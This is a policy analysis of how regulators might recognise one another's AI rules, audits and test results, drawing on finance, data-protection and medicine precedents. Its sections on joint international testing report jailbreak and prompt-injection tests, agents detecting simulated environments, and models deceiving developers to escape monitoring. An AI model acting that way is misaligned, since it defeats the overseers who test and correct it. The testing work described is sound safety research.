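Financial regulators needed years to agree, even though they had a measurable result to work with. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat or an interest rate. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller and takes the loss if one of them cannot pay. To protect itself, it collects collateral, called initial margin, from its members, which are brokers and banks.

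A 2012 EU law allowed a foreign clearing house to serve European members only after the European Commission had found its home country's rules equivalent to the EU's. The Commission also had to find that those rules were binding, that the home authorities enforced them, and that the home country had its own system for recognising foreign clearing houses. European banks faced much higher capital requirements if they used an unrecognised clearing house, so the Commission repeatedly extended temporary relief while it negotiated with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

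American and European regulators announced a "path forward" in July 2013, but their talks then stalled, mainly over margin for exchange-traded contracts. European rules required enough margin to cover two days of price movements, the time it might take to close out a failed member's positions. The American minimum was one day, so the American rule was plainly weaker when the two were compared clause by clause.

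But American clearing houses collected margin gross, on each customer's position separately. European rules let a clearing house collect it net, after cancelling one customer's purchases against another's sales. If daily price changes are independent, the typical price movement grows with the square root of time, so two-day margin is about 1.41 (√2) times one-day margin. The table uses an invented one-day margin of $1,000 per contract.

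| Positions held through one broker | One day, gross (American) | Two days, net (European) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers have bought 100 contracts and sold 80 | $180,000 | $28,000 |
| Customers have bought 180 and sold none | $180,000 | $255,000 |
| The broker has bought 100 for itself | $100,000 | $141,000 |

The American method collects far more when customers' positions offset each other, as they often do. It collects less when the positions are all in the same direction, and it always collects less on the broker's own account, which has no separate customers to count.

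The settlement followed this pattern closely. On 10 February 2016 Jonathan Hill, the EU's financial services commissioner, and Timothy Massad, the chairman of the CFTC, announced that the EU would accept the American method for customers' positions. For members' own positions, American clearing houses that wanted recognition would have to collect two days' margin. They also had to keep margin from jumping sharply in a crisis and hold enough money to survive the failure of their two largest members. Contracts on American farm products were exempt from these conditions. The Commission adopted its equivalence decision on 15 March, and a day later the CFTC agreed to accept many EU rules in place of its own for European clearing houses registered with it. In April the Commission changed the EU's rules so that European clearing houses could also use one-day margin for customers if they collected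 it gross.

This is about as well as an equivalence finding can go. Comparing results showed where the American rules were actually weaker, and a condition fixed that weakness. But the two sides still took two years and seven months to get from the path forward to a deal, even though both had binding laws, experienced supervisors and a result they could express in dollars. If the computation needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 100 in that time.

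In 2019 the EU passed a law that let its own markets authority directly supervise foreign clearing houses on which its financial system depended heavily, instead of leaving this to their home regulators. Europe's largest clearing houses were in the United Kingdom, which had voted to leave the EU. A host country that depends on three or four foreign AI developers might well come to want the same power over them.

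### How the EU's top court struck down two data agreements

The EU's findings on American data protection went much worse. European companies can send personal data abroad without extra safeguards only if the Commission has found that the destination protects it adequately. In July 2000 the Commission made such a finding for American companies that joined Safe Harbour, a set of privacy principles. Companies certified their own compliance, and the US Federal Trade Commission could act against those that broke their promises.

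In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies obtained data held by technology companies. That November the Commission published thirteen recommendations for repairing Safe Harbour, but left the arrangement in force while it negotiated. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had already complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's transfers. His case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which struck down the Commission's Safe Harbour decision on 6 October 2015.

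The court held that "adequate" protection means protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. A foreign country may use different methods, provided they achieve this in practice. Safe Harbour's principles bound the companies that joined it, but American national security requirements overrode them, and Europeans had no effective way to challenge American surveillance. The Commission had examined the principles but had not established what limits American law placed on the government.

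The European Commission's second attempt to approve personal data transfers to the United States, Privacy Shield, took effect in July 2016. It added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle complaints about surveillance, and a yearly joint review. The Commission completed three reviews and found protection adequate each time. On 16 July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield because American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson could not give orders to the intelligence agencies. The court gave the more than 5,000 companies that had joined no transition period.

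It took nine months to replace Safe Harbour and three years to replace Privacy Shield. The third arrangement dates from July 2023 and relies on an American executive order that limited surveillance and created a new body to review complaints. The EU's General Court upheld the arrangement in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed to the higher Court of Justice.

The reviews failed partly because the Commission had a strong interest in the outcome. It had negotiated Privacy Shield, and ending it would have disrupted much trade. An AI regulator would face similar pressure if withdrawing recognition meant cutting off a model that its hospitals and banks used every day.

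The court's reasoning also suggests that a host should look beyond the foreign safety law. If the EU accepted California's rules after carefully comparing SB 53 with the AI Act, a federal statute could still override SB 53, or a federal lawsuit could block it. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as CSIS recounts. An equivalence finding for a state's rules therefore depends partly on a national government that may oppose them.

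Bad decisions about another regulator's rules may last longer for AI than for data protection. Schrems could sue because EU law gives individuals rights over their own data. Someone who might one day be harmed by a badly tested model has a much weaker claim to be heard in court, so a bad decision might stand until something went wrong.

### California's provision for federal rules

The closest thing to an equivalence finding in frontier AI law is SB 53's provision on incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the state's reporting rules. The federal text must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those required by this section".

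A developer that wants to use a designated rule declares this to the Office. From then on, the developer complies with California's reporting duty to the extent that it complies with the federal rule, and breaking the federal rule violates California law. The Office must revoke the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the standard. The provision covers most of the steps in the Canadian example, including withdrawal.

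California's statute does not require a check that federal officials enforce their rule before the state recognises it. California keeps its own power to punish violations, so it can recognise the rule without having to trust the federal regulator. Even voluntary guidance can qualify, and it would become binding on any developer that chose to rely on it. The weakness is that California may lack information, because the statute says that a designated rule need not require reports to the state. California could therefore end up policing a duty to send reports that it never receives.

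The Office does not appear to have designated any rule by early December 2026. It has had very few rules to choose from because Congress has passed no law on frontier incidents.

The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, shows how hard it could be to decide whether one set of rules is as good as another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft's definitions with those in the state laws. The draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" is stricter than California's because it does not require actual harm, such as death or injury, but weaker because it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The draft also exempts developers with revenue of $50 million or less, whereas California's reporting duty applies to every frontier developer.

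Compared clause by clause, the draft fails because it omits deception. The case for accepting it based on results isn't very convincing. It could bring in more reports overall, including early warnings that California's definition misses, but a report about stolen weights doesn't make up for a missing report about a model that deceives its developer, because the two call for different responses. The Office could designate the rule for some incidents and keep its own for deception, if it reads the statute as allowing a partial designation. The phrase "substantially equivalent" doesn't settle how the Office should treat a rule that is better in some respects and worse in others.

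### Floors, preemption and recognition

A federal rule could substitute for California's only if Congress left California's law in force, and for much of 2026 that looked unlikely. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft could have preempted (overridden) all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so much state law.

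Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act was narrower but still barred new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, July 2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The bill relied on private organisations to check companies' safety work. ARI, an advocacy group, objected to the timing because its president, Brad Carson, expected the market for these checks to take years to build, while the states would lose their powers immediately. The bill would in effect have accepted federal oversight as a good enough replacement for state rules before that oversight existed.

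By December the position had reversed. Trahan released an updated summary of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the bill with two newer proposals. They report that none of the three preempts stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside companies and hold models to federal safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding safety standards.

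Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A floor is a minimum that applies everywhere and that states may exceed. Unlike recognition, a floor does not excuse a company from any rules, though the two are easy to confuse because both leave state law in force.

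| Arrangement | Which rules must a company follow? | Who judges whether the federal rule is good enough? | If the federal rule is later weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption (the June draft, the July FRONTIER Act) | Federal only, on the subjects covered | Congress | The state cannot fill the gap |
| Floor (the three current proposals) | Federal and state | Nobody needs to | The state's rule still applies |
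| Recognition (SB 53's provision on incidents) | Federal, if the company chooses it | A state office | The state must end recognition if the rule no longer qualifies |

Under a federal floor, a developer could have to send separate federal and Californian reports about the same incident. Recognition could remove this duplication. If the Office designated the federal reporting rule, the developer could follow that rule alone, and the state could still reverse the designation later.

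A federal floor would also help foreign regulators. At present, the EU would have to assess the rules of California, New York and Illinois separately, then decide what to do about a developer in a state with no frontier law. With a floor, it could make one finding about the national minimum, though not soon. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and the EU would then need time to see whether the federal government enforced them.

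### Would an Illinois audit satisfy the EU?

The Illinois and EU rules are the best existing pair to compare, because both provide for outside review of a company's work. Suppose a developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and plans to release a model in Paris in September 2028. It sends the AI Office an Illinois audit report from March of that year and asks the Office to accept it as the outside evaluation the Code requires.

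The required result depends on which EU text the Office uses, because only the Code calls for outside evaluators. For a signatory with no exception under the Code, the required result is roughly that an outside evaluator has tested the specific model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and that the company has used the findings to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The Illinois audit falls well short on scope. It reviews a developer, and such audits normally check whether a company has met its legal duties and followed its own safety framework. An auditor could truthfully report that the company ran every test it had promised, even if no outsider had repeated any of them. The model released in September may not have existed in March. The audit would probably also leave out large-scale manipulation, which signatories of the Code must assess.

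Illinois and the Code match most closely on independence. Illinois requires an independent auditor and, as CSIS notes, places legal duties on the auditor as well as the developer. The Code requires evaluators who are financially and operationally independent of the company and who reach their own conclusions. The Office could close any remaining difference by adding a condition, such as that the auditor had sold the developer no other services in the previous two years. But independence is only useful alongside expertise, and a firm that is excellent at checking records may have nobody who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

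An auditor can do much of its work with documents and interviews, but an evaluator needs access to the model itself. The Code provides for access to versions with few safeguards where appropriate, because evaluators may not see what a model can do if it refuses dangerous requests. An Illinois auditor could test a model this way if the developer agreed, but the Office could not assume from an audit alone that the auditor had done so.

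The last obstacle is that Illinois's audits are annual, whereas the Code calls for evaluation of each model and again when its risk changes significantly. If the developer released another model in November, it could reach customers four months before the next audit. Twice-yearly audits would shorten the wait but not fix the problem, because the EU needs a review before release.

The Office should therefore not accept the audit as an external evaluation. Illinois would have equally good reason not to accept an external evaluation as an audit, because even excellent tests of one model would not show whether the company had followed its safety framework all year.

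The regulator in Brussels could still use the audit as evidence that a developer has followed its own safety framework. Signatories of the Code commit to checking this at least once a year, and an independent audit would be better evidence than the company's own account. Accepting the audit for this purpose alone would spare the developer some duplicate work, and the external evaluation would still be required.

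A broader finding would need a condition like the one that settled the clearing house dispute. The EU could accept an Illinois auditor's work if the auditor also arranged independent tests of each new model before release. But that condition would reproduce most of the Code's requirement, so the company would save little. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring external safety auditors, so American developers may have auditors in place before Illinois requires them. A foreign regulator will care more about whether those auditors test models or mainly read documents than about how early they start.

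The EU would also have to apply its exceptions fairly. If it lets a signatory release a model without external evaluation because no qualified expert was available, it can't reasonably hold an Illinois-audited company in the same position to the full text of the Code. A fair comparison would consider both the Code's text and how often signatories actually get external evaluations.

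## How test results are accepted across borders

A government that won't accept another country's rules may still accept tests done there, which spares manufacturers from paying for the same test twice. Regulators have arranged this for radios, boats and medicine factories, though several attempts failed. AI institutes have started comparing their tests, but none appears obliged to accept another's results.

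### From a standard to a certificate

Suppose a company in Ohio wants to sell its Wi-Fi router in Germany. It needs a standard, a document that limits how much radio interference a router may cause and describes how to measure it, down to the position of the antenna. A laboratory in Ohio tests the router according to the standard and writes a report.

A German official has no particular reason to trust a foreign laboratory's results, so an accreditor checks the laboratory first. Its experts visit, watch the staff run tests and look at how they calibrate their instruments. They usually assess the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for laboratories. They also expect it to take part in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and compare their results.

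The official may not know the American accreditor either, so accreditors inspect one another. Teams from several countries evaluate each accreditor, and those that pass sign an agreement to treat one another's accreditations as equal to their own.

That agreement does not bind governments. If EU law requires an officially approved body to do a test, an American laboratory can do it only if a treaty allows it. Under such a treaty, the American government typically names the laboratories it considers competent to test against EU rules, and the EU accepts their work unless it has grounds to challenge a laboratory.

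Frontier AI has very little accreditation of this kind. Accredited bodies certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers a company's procedures rather than what its models can do. No accreditor seems to vouch for a laboratory's ability to measure whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and doing so would be hard because there is no agreed standard for measuring this.

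### Article 39 and the models it leaves out

The EU's AI Act allows foreign organisations to test some AI products. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 39* page as of July 2026, a certification body in a non-EU country may do the work of a "notified body" (the EU's name for an independent organisation that certifies products before sale) if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, such as independence and competence, or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance".

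Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows the EU to recognise foreign testers but not foreign laws. Under Recital 127, the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose, but recitals do not create duties by themselves, so the Commission has no binding deadline to do so.

Article 39 is in Chapter III of the Act, which covers high-risk systems. General-purpose models fall under Chapter V, which contains no comparable route. Chapter V doesn't use notified bodies, so there is no such role for a foreign body to fill. The provider of a model with systemic risk can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice or, once one exists, a European harmonised standard. Otherwise, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

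This last option leaves some room for foreign tests. A company could submit an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute as part of its case, and the Commission might find it convincing. But the Commission would be judging evidence about one model, so other companies could not count on the same treatment. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but this is not really recognition of an outside tester.

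The quickest way for the EU to formally accept foreign evaluations of frontier models would probably be through the Code of Practice. The Code already calls for external evaluators, so a revised version could list the foreign institutes whose evaluations count. Extending Article 39 would require amending the Act, and would achieve little unless the Act also made outside evaluation of models mandatory.

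### The six sectors of the 1998 agreement

The EU has already tried the kind of treaty that Recital 127 recommends. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community and the United States covered six sectors, each with its own annex. Under its preamble, accepting the other side's checks had to give a party as much assurance as its own procedures. Expectations were high, but the agreement was difficult to negotiate and put into practice (Pelkmans and Correia de Brito, *Transatlantic MRAs*, 2015).

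| Sector | What each side would accept | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Tests and certificates from named bodies | Worked |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another) | The same | Worked |
| Recreational boats | The same | Came into operation |
| Electrical safety | The same | Failed |
| Medical devices | Inspections of manufacturers' quality systems, and some product evaluations | Never got past the preparatory stage |
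| Medicines | Inspections of factories | Failed at first, then worked from 2017 in a revised form |

The telecoms and electromagnetic annexes required little of the regulators. The American communications regulator already relied on private laboratories and was beginning to let private bodies certify equipment, so it could easily accept European ones. USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* record how the two sides then listed approved testing bodies under these two annexes.

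The electrical safety annex failed because OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, ran its own programme for approving laboratories. OSHA held that American law required it to assess each laboratory itself, including European ones that their own governments had already designated. European laboratories could have applied to OSHA without a treaty, so the annex gave them almost nothing. The gap remained a quarter of a century later, when the European industry body Orgalim (2023) asked for a new agreement on machinery and electrical equipment. It wanted only mutual acceptance of test results, with each market keeping its own requirements, and expected "limited, but significant" benefits.

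The stakes were higher for medical devices, because a mistake could kill a patient. The annex covered inspection reports on manufacturers' quality systems and certain product evaluations, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained in the Federal Register (1998). In Europe, private companies did much of this work. TACD objected that the annex gave a public regulator's duties to private bodies in another country, which domestic authorities could not easily oversee. It added that European regulators themselves thought mutual recognition should never apply to product approvals. The US and the EU never built enough confidence in each other's assessors to put the annex into full operation.

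In both successful electronics annexes, the agency that had to rely on foreign testers already relied on private testers at home. OSHA and the FDA were used to making the judgement themselves, and a treaty negotiated by trade officials did not change that. Before signing an AI agreement, a government should therefore involve the officials who will have to use the foreign results.

Orgalim also asked negotiators to address problems caused by the US federal system. These problems would be at least as serious for AI, since all binding US frontier AI laws are state laws. Even if the federal government signed a treaty on evaluations, a state office might still decide whether a foreign evaluation satisfied state law.

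### How drug inspectors came to rely on each other

The medicines annex covers factory inspections, which check, for example, whether a plant keeps its equipment clean and makes every batch to the same recipe. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine. Even within that limited scope, the 1998 version was "never fully implemented", according to *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) by EMA, the EU's medicines agency.

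The revised version followed years of joint inspection pilot projects. In June 2017 the EU confirmed that the FDA had the skills, staff and procedures to inspect factories to a standard equivalent to its own. The FDA had more to assess, because each EU country has its own inspectors. When the annex took effect on 1 November 2017, the FDA had approved eight countries, which EMA listed at the time as Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It approved the others in batches, with Germany among the last in June 2019 and Slovakia the final one on 11 July. The FDA took five years to assess all 28 countries, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

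The FDA could stop repeating a country's inspections once it had approved that country's inspectors. European importers could stop re-testing batches of American medicines only after the FDA had approved the inspectors of every country on the list, and they still need a manufacturer's certificate for each batch. Both sides kept the right to inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time.

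The EU and the US also extended their agreement slowly. Veterinary medicines needed a separate round of assessments, which ran from 2023 until May 2026. The agreement still doesn't cover human vaccines. Since October 2025, EU countries have been able to rely on FDA inspections of factories in other parts of the world, but they decide case by case.

For AI, the closest equivalent would be for Canada to assess whether the London institute runs evaluations competently and, if it does, use its reports without repeating the work. Canada would still decide what to do about the model, so this is a much smaller commitment than accepting the institute's opinion that a model is safe.

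The number of assessments could become a problem. If ten institutes each assessed the other nine, they would need 90 assessments. Joint teams could instead assess each institute once on behalf of everyone, as accreditors do, which would take only ten.

### The network and its joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has not tried anything like this, but it has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network had changed its name following a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and that the UK had become coordinator.

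No member appears to be obliged to accept another's test results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes meetings, guidance and shared research, but mentions no such duty. The Paris declaration of November 2026 does not seem to have added one. Such a duty would be of little use to most of the institutes anyway, because they don't decide whether a company has complied with a law. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which is also a regulator.

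The members have, however, tested the same models together.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a multilingual knowledge test | 14, in the multilingual test |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in five categories, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts | 10 |
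| Third exercise, fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models as agents and two as graders | 156 tasks in each language | 9 |
| Third exercise, hacking | UK, EU AI Office and Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking challenges | Not compared |

The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the other two. The models were also well behind today's frontier. The members mainly wanted to learn how to test together, and they warned against reading too much into the scores.

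*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first exercise, which is the most useful for judging whether one country can accept another's test results. Three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics questions, after showing it eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British test and 89.9% in Singapore's, where it therefore seemed to make almost three times as many mistakes as in the American test.

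The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to pick out the final number. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

Debugging could not remove the differences on the reading test, which included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make up answers. The American team asked the model to reason first and spent time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions and did not ask for reasoning. The scores out of 100 were 82.7 for the US, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. Each score was correct for the way the team ran the test, but the American result was closer to the best the model could do, while the British result showed how it performed with little help.

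Suppose a law restricted any model that scored 80 or more on a test of this kind. The model would be restricted under the American result but not under the other two. If a treaty required the three governments to accept one another's results, the developer could choose which laboratory ran the test, and would presumably choose the one in London.

### Who decides what counts as a safe answer

The second exercise tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Protection was usually slightly weaker outside English. Attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions were the most successful.

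A third model also graded the answers, which is much cheaper than using people. It disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The tested model often gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the automatic grader detected only the warning.

The Canadian team also found a legal problem. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user would have been lawful there. A British or French evaluator could correctly mark the same answer as a failure if the copyright still applied in their country. Most of the catastrophic risks that frontier laws cover do not depend on local law in this way, but the EU also asks about manipulation and fundamental rights, on which countries could easily differ.

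Grading became harder still when the models acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. In the third exercise, an agent might receive a request to commit fraud, or an innocent request that led it to a file with malicious instructions hidden in it. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent behaved safely about 46% of the time on average, and the other about 23%. The automatic graders' verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient.

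The human graders sometimes disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Two institutes could have the same model, task and complete record of the agent's actions, and still report different results because they had not settled that question beforehand.

### Why an electrical test travels better

The laboratory in Ohio measures a router's interference in a unit that everyone uses, and the standard gives both the method and the limit. An AI evaluator has to make many more choices, such as how to word the prompts, and each can change the score.

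A model's test result depends on how many attempts it gets, because it may fail a hacking task on one attempt and solve it on the next. In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues found that one model had mixed results on 45 of the 79 tasks in a hacking test, solving each on some of its ten attempts and failing on others. If a model has a probability p of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 20%, ten attempts give an 89% chance. One laboratory could therefore report 20% and another 89% for the same model, and both would be correct. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can try repeatedly without anyone noticing, and the lower if a single failure would raise the alarm.

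Evaluators also choose how much computation the model may use. In the hacking tests, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) made almost no difference. But UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warns that a more capable model might make better use of the extra tokens, so a limit that was high enough one year could lead evaluators to miss a dangerous skill the next.

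Test results also depend on the tools and the test environment. The same account reports that the models ran into faults in their virtual computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved by other means, but the laboratory's setup may have caused some of the failures.

A model's name is not enough to identify the version a laboratory tested. Companies that host a model may limit how much text it can read at once or compress it to save money, which can materially change its capabilities, according to guidance the network published in July 2026. A developer may also update a model after the test.

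Seah and colleagues found that removing one tool or changing the agent's instructions had no significant effect on the hacking scores. The choice of test mattered most. One model's score fell when the evaluators raised the "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random, while the other's barely changed. The full report and UK AISI's summary differ on which model's score fell. This is probably a labelling mistake, but a foreign regulator who had read only one of the documents could not have spotted it.

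Small tests add sampling error. If the 156 tasks in the fraud and leaks test were a random sample of possible tasks, a pass rate of 46% would have a standard error of √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156), or about 4 percentage points. Two equally good laboratories testing the same model on separate samples of this size could easily get pass rates up to 11 points apart. An agreement to recognise scores would need to state how large a difference the parties will accept.

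Careful laboratories can also all agree on a misleading number. Tiedrich (2026) points out in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* that many AI tests fail to predict how a model performs in real use. Some agents in the third exercise detected that their surroundings were simulated, a problem that does not arise when a laboratory tests a router. As of December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also finds frontier models harder to monitor than before.

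Finally, there is rarely an agreed pass mark. Frontier laws mostly leave developers to decide what level of risk is acceptable and to describe it in their safety frameworks. If the British government reports that a model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks, the Canadian government has no agreed standard for judging whether that is too many, so the two could accept the same figure and still reach opposite decisions.

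### What the network has agreed on

In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus on how to run evaluations, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. Evaluators should also check records of what the model did for signs that something went wrong, and adjust the test depending on whether they want to know the best a model can do or how it performs in normal use.

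These principles are sensible and would have prevented some of the trouble in the first joint test, but they are quite general. The members left open how much evaluators should share, how flexible a common report template should be, and whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. A host regulator would want the first two questions settled before relying on a foreign report.

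*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the network (NAAIMES) published in July 2026, gives more detail. It builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency, and is written for independent evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading.

Its advice on comparability resolves part of the reading-test problem. Evaluators comparing models should always grade the answers the same way. They may give models different instructions to find out what each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. By this standard, the US and the UK could both defend their prompts in the first exercise, but only if each said which question it was answering.

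NAAIMES also warns that an evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score improves may end up with prompts that work only on the questions used to adjust them. It suggests trying out ideas on two to five questions, refining the prompts on roughly 70% to 80% of the rest, and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the reported score. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and evaluators can keep more questions for the final score if the test is large.

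Evaluators should keep complete records of the model's inputs and outputs, the grader's marks, the exact model version, the hosting company, the test code version and all the settings. With these records, a second laboratory could find the kind of mistake that took three institutes several weeks of meetings to resolve in 2024.

However, the guidance leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, expert assessments of specialised skills, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something. Those are the evaluations a regulator would most want to assess the risk of hacking or biological weapons. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it offers no pass marks. Members plan to work on agents next.

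The EU may be the first place where the guidance has some legal use. NAAIMES notes that the Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and to measure what they are meant to measure. A company that followed the network's methods could reasonably argue that it had met those requirements, at least for simple tests. The AI Office would find it awkward to reject methods it had helped write.

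### Accepting records before verdicts

Despite these difficulties, governments could begin recognizing one another's AI evaluations before the science settles. They could first agree on methods, then accept one another's raw records as evidence, while each host government still decides what the evidence means.

Suppose the British government tests a model's hacking skills and sends the Canadian government the complete records. Canadian experts could see how hard the British team had tried, discard tasks on which the virtual computer had failed, and grade the rest by their own criteria. They could also repeat a small random sample. This would take far less time than a full evaluation, and the developer would not have to arrange access for a complete second round of tests. The medicines annex works similarly, since an American official can use a German inspection report without accepting a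 German decision about the medicine.

The strongest objection is the need for secrecy. The records of a biological weapons test may contain instructions that no government wants to circulate, and published test questions may end up in the next model's training data. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should share enough detail for others to trust and use a result. UK AISI describes the proposal as asking evaluators to be as open as possible about methods but to withhold sensitive biological, chemical and cyber material. Recognition based on public reports would therefore be weakest for the most dangerous capabilities.

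Governments could partly solve this problem by sharing the sensitive records only with each other, or by letting a visiting expert read them in London. Developers would also have to agree, because the records may reveal commercial secrets. A country with no security agreement with Britain would probably get only a summary, and would have to decide how far to trust it.

Records also can't show what would have happened with a prompt that nobody tried. The American test proved that the model could score 82.7 on reading, so the British score of 73.3 was not its limit. A host could therefore act at once on a competent foreign finding that a model has a dangerous skill, even if the two countries test differently, but it should check the records before accepting a finding that the skill is absent.

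## Who gets access to a model for testing

Before governments can exchange test records, a tester needs access to the model. The router company in Ohio can send a router to the laboratory, but an AI developer has to let outsiders use an unreleased model that rivals and foreign spies would like to steal and that the developer's own government may treat as a security asset. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two American companies to keep new models from British testers, who had no legal means of objecting.

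### What a tester needs

Testers need access to a model before release so that they can find dangers before users are exposed to them. They also need a version with fewer safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. In its July 2026 tests, the UK's AI Security Institute switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests, to measure the models' full abilities (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). The results therefore describe what could happen if those safeguards failed better than they describe ordinary use.

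How much a tester can see inside the model also matters. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes three levels of access.

| Level | What the tester gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers, with basic documentation | Finding obvious weaknesses |
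| Grey-box | Some internal data, the model's raw written reasoning, the ability to train it further, and fuller documents on training and safeguards | Drawing out skills that ordinary prompts miss |
| White-box | The weights, the training data and the developer's own test findings | Probably the most accurate view of the risks |

The raw reasoning is valuable because it may show that a model has recognised that it is being tested. But each step down the table also increases what a thief could steal.

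Testers also need time and computing power. The British institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A developer could give testers the right model but allow them only a few days and a small computing budget, and still get a falsely reassuring report.

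### What a host regulator can demand

The EU has the strongest legal position for getting access to models. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the European Commission request a provider's documents. If those are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or other technical means. It can fine a provider that refuses. But these powers may come too late for testing before release, because the Act's duties mostly depend on the provider placing the model on the EU market.

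Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled how much access is sufficient. The promise concerns independent evaluators, so it does not give a foreign government institute a right to test models.

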